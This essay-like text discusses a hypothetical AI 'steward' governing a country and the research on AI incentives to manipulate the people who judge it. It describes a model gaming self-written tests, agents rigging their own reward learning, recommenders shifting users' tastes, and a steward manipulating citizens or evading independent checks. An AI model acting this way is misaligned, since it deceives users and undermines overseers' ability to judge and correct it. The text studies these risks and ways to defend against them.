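An AI that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but a longer planning horizon can make influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the AI can change a person's mind once and permanently. If the AI can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then an AI maximising real-time reward will cause the change as long as it plans far enough ahead, however much reward it loses at first. A short horizon would not suit a steward responsible for dams and pensions, which would have to plan decades ahead.

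But a short horizon creates other incentives. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less next month. A recommender optimized only for the next click will choose that headline, while one optimized over a longer period can account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefits of both. They train an AI on one step at a time, but an overseer rewards each step for how useful it is likely to be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the AI has no reason to learn long-term schemes that the overseer wouldn't understand.

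In one experiment, a Google model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if the program passed. This is a little like letting a steward design its own wellbeing index. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. With the new method, the model received a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

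The method removes the reward for making a future test easier, but the AI is still rewarded for persuading the overseer that the present step is a good one, so the method can't prevent flattery in a single reply. The AI might also have picked up the aim of influencing people from another part of its training.

Another drawback is that the overseer has to score each step without seeing its results, because once approval depends on outcomes, multi-step schemes can again increase the AI's reward. A steward trained this way would get its reward for a dam when experts approved the plans, and nobody could adjust that reward if the dam later burst.

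### Goals an AI cannot steer

A steward would also have to learn what citizens want while governing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the danger that an AI in this position will steer its own learning towards whichever goal is easiest to achieve. The paper defines two properties that would help prevent this.

- A learning process is unriggable if nothing the AI does changes, on average, the goal it will end up with.
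- It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that are outside the AI's control, so that the AI can discover the goal but can't affect it.

The running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. She would earn 10 points for becoming a banker if banking is her goal, but only 1 point for becoming a doctor if medicine is her goal.

| What the child expects her parents to recommend | Type of learning process | What she can do by choosing whom to ask |
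|---|---|---|
| The same career, though she doesn't know which | Uninfluenceable | Only find out which career it is |
| Either career with equal probability, each parent independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Change the answer if they disagree, but not the odds |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | Riggable | Choose her own career |

In the riggable case, she will ask her mother even if asking loses her a point whichever career she ends up with, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

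A learner can also rig the learning process by not asking for guidance. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the AI could have earned 0.9 points by following that advice. Instead it avoided both parents and went for the banker's money. Until it asked, its goal was defined as an even mixture of the two careers, so it expected 4.9 points, but it got −0.1 when judged by the correct goal. A steward could similarly avoid holding a referendum on a policy it found convenient.

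An unriggable process can still give an AI an incentive to influence its goal, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the point for losing instead. Either way, the chance that its goal will be a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

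Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an AI to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour, the AI can write those instructions itself. They could instead tell it to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI could still put its own instructions in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from them about what would otherwise have been there.

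*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a similar idea to flattery. The method ties a language model's answer to the one it would have given without pressure from the user, while letting real evidence change it. On the paper's benchmark, the model resisted pressure and responded to evidence essentially every time. The paper presents this result as an upper bound, since the method needs a version of the conversation with the pressure removed. The method would stop a steward from flattering citizens but not from changing what they want.

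A steward with the envelope instruction would pursue what citizens would have wanted if it had never governed. After twenty years, it would be serving imaginary people who had never used its hospitals or attended its schools. The real citizens couldn't correct it. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

This is awkward for republicans such as Pettit, who would want citizens to be able to redirect the steward. That power gives the steward a reason to influence them. Without it, the steward would have less to gain from changing their minds, but it would be their master.

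### Ignoring one causal path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) includes the envelope method in a more general approach. The approach uses a diagram with arrows from an AI's action to the things the action affects, and from those things to the reward. The AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the action through that thing to the reward.

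A steward's choice of syllabus might affect its reward by two paths. Better teaching could make pupils more skilled and the country richer, and history lessons that flatter the steward could make voters more loyal to it. The designers could keep the first path and cut the second by calculating the reward as if voters' opinions had developed in some default way, whatever the syllabus.

The paper illustrates this with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the AI can push him into the river. An ordinary AI pushes him in. If the designers calculate the reward as if he always stayed on the path, pushing him gains nothing and the AI goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way.

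Such an AI wouldn't use the man as a means to its end, but it would have no reason to pull him out either. A steward indifferent to citizens' opinions would likewise have no reason to correct their mistakes about it. It wouldn't hide hospital death rates to protect its reputation, but it also wouldn't publish them to keep people informed unless its designers gave it some other reason to.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed but did not stop the change, without much loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

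Cutting the path therefore makes people safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. The 2022 paper calls this condition stability and compares it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. That is less plausible under a steward that runs the schools and the main news service, because most influences would pull the same way. It is also hard to prove that people's opinions are stable, although one example is enough to show that they are not.

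### A limit on how far preferences may move

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good. They think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often, and they propose limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift people's preferences. Their paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments.

The limit requires a baseline, which is another policy the AI could have followed. For each date, one measures the distance between people's expected preferences under the AI's actual policy and under the baseline. The AI must keep the sum of these distances within a fixed budget and each distance below a cap.

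Suppose citizens' desire to choose their own town would stay at 80 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, but would fall by one point a year under the steward. The gap would be 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. With a budget of 100, the steward would break the limit in the fourteenth year, when the yearly gaps add up to 105. The rule could therefore catch a steward that closed towns too slowly for anyone to protest.

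Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. With a cap just above 10 points, the steward could move opinion by 10 points in a single year and hold it there until the budget ran out. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows each year.

The formula also compares averages. If the steward made half the citizens 10 points keener on choosing and the other half 10 points less keen, the average wouldn't change and the measured distance would be zero. This matters because influence can do most of its harm at the extremes, as it did among Germans who grew up in the 1930s.

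### Who chooses the baseline

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance open. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. For a steward's schools, the choice of baseline could decide whether the steward passes. Suppose 60 per cent of school leavers think the government should assign people to towns, and the cap is 10 percentage points.

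| Baseline | School leavers who would agree under it | Gap | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous government's schools | 30% | 30 points | No |
| A neighbouring country's schools | 45% | 15 points | No |
| The steward's own syllabus from ten years ago | 55% | 5 points | Yes |

None of these is neutral, since the previous government also had reasons to want loyal pupils. Minimal intervention isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran accept that it is the wrong baseline where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because leaving those preferences alone would preserve the harm. Someone has to decide which preferences deserve protection, much as Nussbaum had to decide which goods belonged on her list.

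A steward that chose its own baseline could choose one that permitted whatever it planned to do. Citizens could vote on the baseline, but after twenty years the steward's schools would have influenced most of the voters. The founders could fix the baseline before the steward took power, but that would bind later generations to the founders' opinions.

Fixing the baseline in advance seems the best of these options, especially if people shielded from the steward's influence could revise it later. But nobody would be living under the baseline, so estimates of what people would have wanted under it would become less reliable every year, and the steward would probably have the best data for making them.

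### Influence that nobody aims at

A steward with no incentive to shape its judges would still shape them. It might choose a syllabus purely to raise exam results and drop local history because few exams covered it. Twenty years later, hardly anyone would know how the country had governed itself before the steward, so people would have fewer alternatives to compare it with.

Removing the incentive would still make approval better evidence. Suppose again that 90 per cent of citizens would approve of a good steward and 30 per cent of a bad one. If a bad steward used its influence to raise its approval to 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio of one citizen's approval would fall from 3 to 2.25. If its influence were accidental and equally likely to raise approval to 40 per cent or lower it to 20, the average would be 30 per cent and the ratio would stay at 3.

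But accidental influence probably wouldn't be so balanced, because people tend to get used to whatever they have. If it raised a bad steward's approval to 40 per cent three times out of four and lowered it to 20 per cent otherwise, the average would be 35 per cent and the ratio about 2.6.

The incentive could also return through how people choose stewards. In the recommender simulation, the most successful systems periodically replaced the least successful ones. To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues had to change the score that decided which systems survived, so that altered tastes no longer raised it. Suppose voters chose between several versions of the steward every five years. Versions that happened to make people more approving would tend to win, and after enough elections the surviving version might be very good at producing approval, even though nobody had trained it to do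 that.

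## Which judges could stay independent of the steward

Even a steward with no incentive to win approval would affect how people judge it, so an observer needs some judges it hasn't influenced. A useful judge lives with the results of the steward's rule, such as how long she waits for an operation, but gets her news, schooling and advice from someone else. Knowing nothing about the steward isn't enough to make someone a useful judge.

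### Standards from before the steward

The founders could write down what would count as good rule before the steward takes office. The steward can't have influenced those standards unless it helped to write them. For example, the founders could publish a wellbeing index that weights health and political voice equally, and leave copies abroad. If the steward later changed the weights to raise its score, anyone could recalculate it with the original weights.

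The steward could still distort the measurements. If it collects the figures, it can falsify them, and even accurate figures can mislead. For example, a rule that makes it harder to join a hospital waiting list also shortens the list. The founders would therefore need to decide who collects the data as well as what to measure.

The main drawback of old standards is that they can preserve old mistakes, much like an AI that freezes people's initial preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what an AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

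A reasonable compromise is to let later generations amend the standards but keep publishing the steward's score under the original ones. If the steward did well only under the amended standards, people could ask who had proposed the amendment.

### Towns the steward doesn't talk to

A country could also keep some towns outside the steward's influence. These towns would have the steward's hospitals, dams and taxes, but their own schools, newspapers and assistants. Comparing them with other towns would give an estimate of π, the probability that a person adopts the steward's opinion in place of her own.

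Suppose 45 per cent of people approve of the steward in the shielded towns and 80 per cent approve elsewhere. If the shielded towns show what everyone would have thought without the steward's influence, then 55 of every 100 people elsewhere would have disapproved, and the steward has won over 35 of them:

π = (0.80 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 0.64.

Economists call this the persuasion rate, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it in *Persuasion* to compare studies from different fields. If some people in the first group missed the message, or some in the second group received it, they also divide by the difference in exposure between the two groups.

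The 45 per cent may be more useful than π. If people who judge for themselves are right more often than not, and their mistakes are unrelated, then disapproval by most of a large group of them is strong evidence of bad rule, even with the 80 per cent elsewhere.

But the same two poll results could have other explanations.

| What might explain 80% and 45% | Approval in ordinary towns without the steward's influence | True π |
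|---|---|---|
| The towns are alike and nothing spills over | 45% | 0.64 |
| A fifth of people in the shielded towns hear the steward's messages anyway | 36% | 0.69 |
| The shielded towns were more critical to begin with | 60% | 0.50 |

Spillover is likely, since the students in Beijing passed censored news to their roommates, and it is easy to correct for it wrongly. In the second row, someone who allowed for the difference in exposure but still used 45 per cent as the uninfluenced figure would get 0.80, which is too high. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates persuasion. Backlash leads to an underestimate instead. If the steward won over 40 people in every 100 and put off 5 who would otherwise have approved, the gap would still be 35 points.

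Shielded towns chosen by lottery would probably resemble the others. Where a lottery is impossible, *Learning the effect of persuasion via difference-in-differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) offers a way to compare changes over time. Suppose approval rose from 50 to 80 per cent in a region that received the steward's assistance, and from 40 to 45 per cent in a region that didn't. If approval in the first region would also have risen by 5 points without the assistance, the steward won over 25 of the 45 people in every 100 who would have disapproved, so π is about 0.56. The estimate depends on the assumption that approval would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the assistance.

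The steward would know which towns were shielded. It could give them unusually good hospitals, so that people there approved too and its influence looked small. Auditors would therefore need to compare services as well as opinions.

If the steward's tutor teaches mathematics very well, a lottery would also deny some children in these towns a better education. A related problem arose in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have heard from the children.

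### Independent or just ignorant

A steward could fairly object that people in the shielded towns are ignorant. They might blame the steward for a food shortage because nobody told them about the drought that caused it. The 35-point gap would then reflect what the steward had taught everyone else, and the 80 per cent would be the better-informed verdict. We can't settle this with the formula for π, because someone who learned something true counts the same in it as someone who was fooled.

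It would help to make some of the shielded towns a third group. Outside auditors could check the facts the steward relies on and give them to these towns, along with any important facts the steward left out. The table shows how to interpret the results if approval is still 45 per cent in the other shielded towns and 80 per cent in ordinary ones.

| Approval in shielded towns that received the facts | Part of the 35-point gap the facts explain | π, using these towns as the baseline |
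|---|---|---|
| 47% | 2 points | 0.62 |
| 60% | 15 points | 0.50 |
| 75% | 30 points | 0.20 |

The steward's complaint would be largely right if the figure were 75 per cent, but at 47 per cent the steward would have to explain what else it had taught people that made them approve.

The steward might have an answer, since not everything worth learning fits in an auditor's report. Someone who had spent years studying economics with the steward might understand its budget much better than someone who had read a list of checked facts. In that case, shielding people from the steward would make them worse judges, and no experiment could completely avoid that problem.

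But ignorance is often less damaging than influence of unknown size. As with Condorcet's voters, a large group of shielded judges can make up for how little each one knows, whereas adding judges can't correct for that influence. A larger group doesn't help if the shielded judges share a mistake. If none of them has heard about the drought, they may all blame the steward for the shortage.

### People who have lived both ways

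In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the way to find out which of two pleasures is better is to ask people who have experienced both. For a steward, these judges would be people who have lived under it and under another government, so they would avoid the charge of ignorance.

People who have lived under both governments could still favor the more familiar one, so it would help to compare those who grew up under the steward and later lived abroad with those who made the opposite move. If both groups prefer the steward, attachment to one's first home can't explain both results. If each group prefers the place it grew up in, their answers are weak evidence about either government. Because migrants choose to move, a better design would send randomly selected young adults abroad for a few years and bring foreigners in on the same terms.

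Mill thought that people who had experienced what he called the higher pleasures but settled for lower ones had usually lost the capacity to enjoy the higher kind. That may be true of some people, but it also gives anyone an excuse to disqualify a judge whose answer they dislike. The steward could say that citizens who preferred life abroad had become too impatient to appreciate its society, while its critics could say that those who preferred the steward had lost their taste for freedom. Either side would need evidence of the lost capacity besides the preference itself.

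Without exchanges, the steward could get rid of these judges just by waiting. After thirty years, everyone who had been an adult under the previous government would be at least 48, and after eighty years almost none of them would be alive.

### Leaving

People also judge a government by leaving it. Many East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up, although official election results showed almost unanimous support for the government. A person who moves gives up her job and her neighbours, so leaving is a more serious judgment than a survey answer.

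The steward could discourage people from leaving by refusing to pay pensions abroad, or by having the assistant exaggerate the crime rate in other countries. It could also raise its approval rating by encouraging critics to leave. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens approve of it, and it persuades 30 of the 40 critics to emigrate. Approval rises to 86 per cent (60 of the remaining 70), though no one has changed their mind. An observer would have to count the people who left and ask them why they went.

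Staying is much weaker evidence than leaving. A woman may stay because she cares for her father, or because the neighbouring countries are worse. If stewards governed everywhere, or one steward governed the whole world, she would have nowhere else to go. But unlike most of these designs, a right to leave protects the person who uses it even if nobody studies her decision.

### Advice from rival AI systems

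A citizen can't check most of what the steward tells her, but an AI adviser might be able to. A different company could build the adviser from sources the steward didn't write, and the country could pay that company to find mistakes in the steward's claims. If a random sample of citizens used the adviser for a year and still approved of the steward, they would at least have heard informed criticism of it first.

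A rival adviser would have influence of its own, and its owner might want to replace the steward. Citizens could use several advisers with different owners, but their agreement would be weaker evidence if they all relied on the steward's statistics. The steward could also undermine their independence by deciding which advisers got a licence.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether such an adviser could protect people from skilled manipulation. Optimists argue that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose a citizen asks the steward what she owes her country, and it drafts twenty natural-sounding replies and sends the one most likely to make her loyal. An equally capable adviser could tell which way that reply pushes her. One such reply wouldn't prove manipulation, but if ordinary replies pushed people towards and away from loyalty equally often, ten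 in a row towards loyalty would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand.

However, the citizen's adviser sees only the reply the steward sent, not the nineteen it rejected. If the steward deserves the citizen's loyalty, an honest conversation would also make her more loyal, so the adviser would need to know where honest discussion leads before it could recognise a suspicious pattern. This is manageable for questions of fact, where the adviser can point out the error, but much harder for moral questions, where neither the citizen nor her adviser may be able to find the flaw in a bad argument.

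Alternatively, the adviser could predict how a person's opinions would develop naturally and warn others when they change in some other way. This could punish people for changing their minds through their own thinking. Suppose a woman who has always trusted the authorities decides, after years of reflection, that assigning people to towns is wrong. Her friends' advisers warn them that someone may have compromised her, and her friends stop listening to her. Over time, people's opinions would depend on what the advisers expected. Mistaken expectations would be hard to correct, because anyone who tried might look compromised too.

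It seems better to respond to a warning by asking for her arguments. If she gives one that others can check, it doesn't matter much who first suggested it to her.

### Undue influence in English law

English courts have dealt with a similar problem for centuries. They can cancel a gift if the recipient had improper influence over the giver, even without proof of threats or lies.

The best-known case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), described in Allen's *Allcard v Skinner* (2022). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and gave its Mother Superior money and railway stock. She couldn't take outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The Court of Appeal found no excessive pressure and no personal profit, but it still presumed that influence had produced the gifts. She lost only because she waited six years after leaving to ask for her property back.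 The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities* reported that one of the judges, Lord Justice Lindley, said the doctrine exists to stop people from being victimised by others, not to save them from their own folly.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained that courts normally infer undue influence when the giver trusted or depended on the recipient and ordinary motives don't readily explain the transaction. Giving away nearly everything one owns might meet the second condition, unlike a child's birthday present to a parent. When both conditions are met, the recipient has to produce evidence that the giver decided freely.

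The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) shows how demanding this can be. A sick retired teacher gave £297,005, almost 92 per cent of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who looked after him. She never told him how large the gift was. The trial judge found that he had meant to make it, but the Court of Appeal set it aside because the neighbour hadn't shown that he made it after "full, free and informed thought".

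Recipients often try to meet this burden by showing that the giver had independent advice. In *Etridge*, wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The Lords said that a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain the risks and tell her that the choice is hers. The bank must give the solicitor the financial details he needs. But the Lords recognised that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be under someone's influence. They also let the same solicitor act for the husband, partly because a separate one would cost more. In the case reported in Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the court required advice good enough to free the giver's judgment, so a solicitor's involvement wasn't enough by itself.

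A country could adopt the same rule for its steward. Routine decisions, such as a vote on a bus route, would stand. But if citizens voted to extend the steward's term or abolish a court, the law would presume that the steward had influenced them. The vote would take effect only if the steward could show that the citizens had received independent advice and all the relevant records. This seems fairer than asking citizens to prove its influence, because the steward has most of the evidence.

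The comparison fails in important ways. Miss Allcard left the sisterhood and took her complaint to a court it didn't control. Most of the steward's citizens will never leave, and their judges and solicitors may have attended its schools. English courts also compare a gift with what people ordinarily do, but after thirty years under a steward, giving it more power may be ordinary. Power is also harder to return than the railway stock Miss Allcard gave the sisterhood.

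Even where the rule worked, it would mainly show that people had consented. A free vote for the steward might still be a mistake, just as an adult can freely make a foolish gift under English law.

### The last judge

Yudkowsky's essay proposes an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. He considered asking a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge could answer only yes or no, because Yudkowsky thought that letting someone adjust the outcome would amount to letting them take over the world, whereas a veto would leave humanity no worse off than before. He wasn't sure the plan would need such a judge.

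The essay doesn't forbid the steward from preparing the judge, but her answer would be worth little if it had prepared her. A steward that had talked to her for ten years could probably get her to accept almost anything. It would be better to choose her by lottery from a shielded town shortly before the decision, and to let people outside the steward's control describe the outcome to her.

An unprepared judge would also reject many good futures, as the Americans of 1800 might have done. Suppose she would accept 20 per cent of good outcomes and 5 per cent of bad ones. Her approval would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the outcome being good, but her rejection would have a ratio of 0.84, which is almost no evidence against it. Her approval would be fairly reliable, but requiring it would mean losing four in five good outcomes.

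The steward also mustn't be able to keep submitting proposals until the judges approve one. If each bad proposal has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 14 per cent after three attempts and 64 per cent after twenty. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three attempts for the AI's programmers, because trying many designs would let them pick one that suited them.

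*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that such a judge wouldn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. There is currently no reliable way to tell a good aim from one whose results would be worse than extinction, and a single judge might not be able to tell either.

A veto is also less useful once a steward is in office. Yudkowsky's judge can safely say no because the AI hasn't started, but switching off a steward after twenty years could leave hospitals with nobody who knows how to run them. A judge could still veto a step the steward hadn't taken yet, such as abolishing elections. To reject the steward altogether, she would need to know that people could manage without it, so the country would have to keep training doctors and engineers to work without it.
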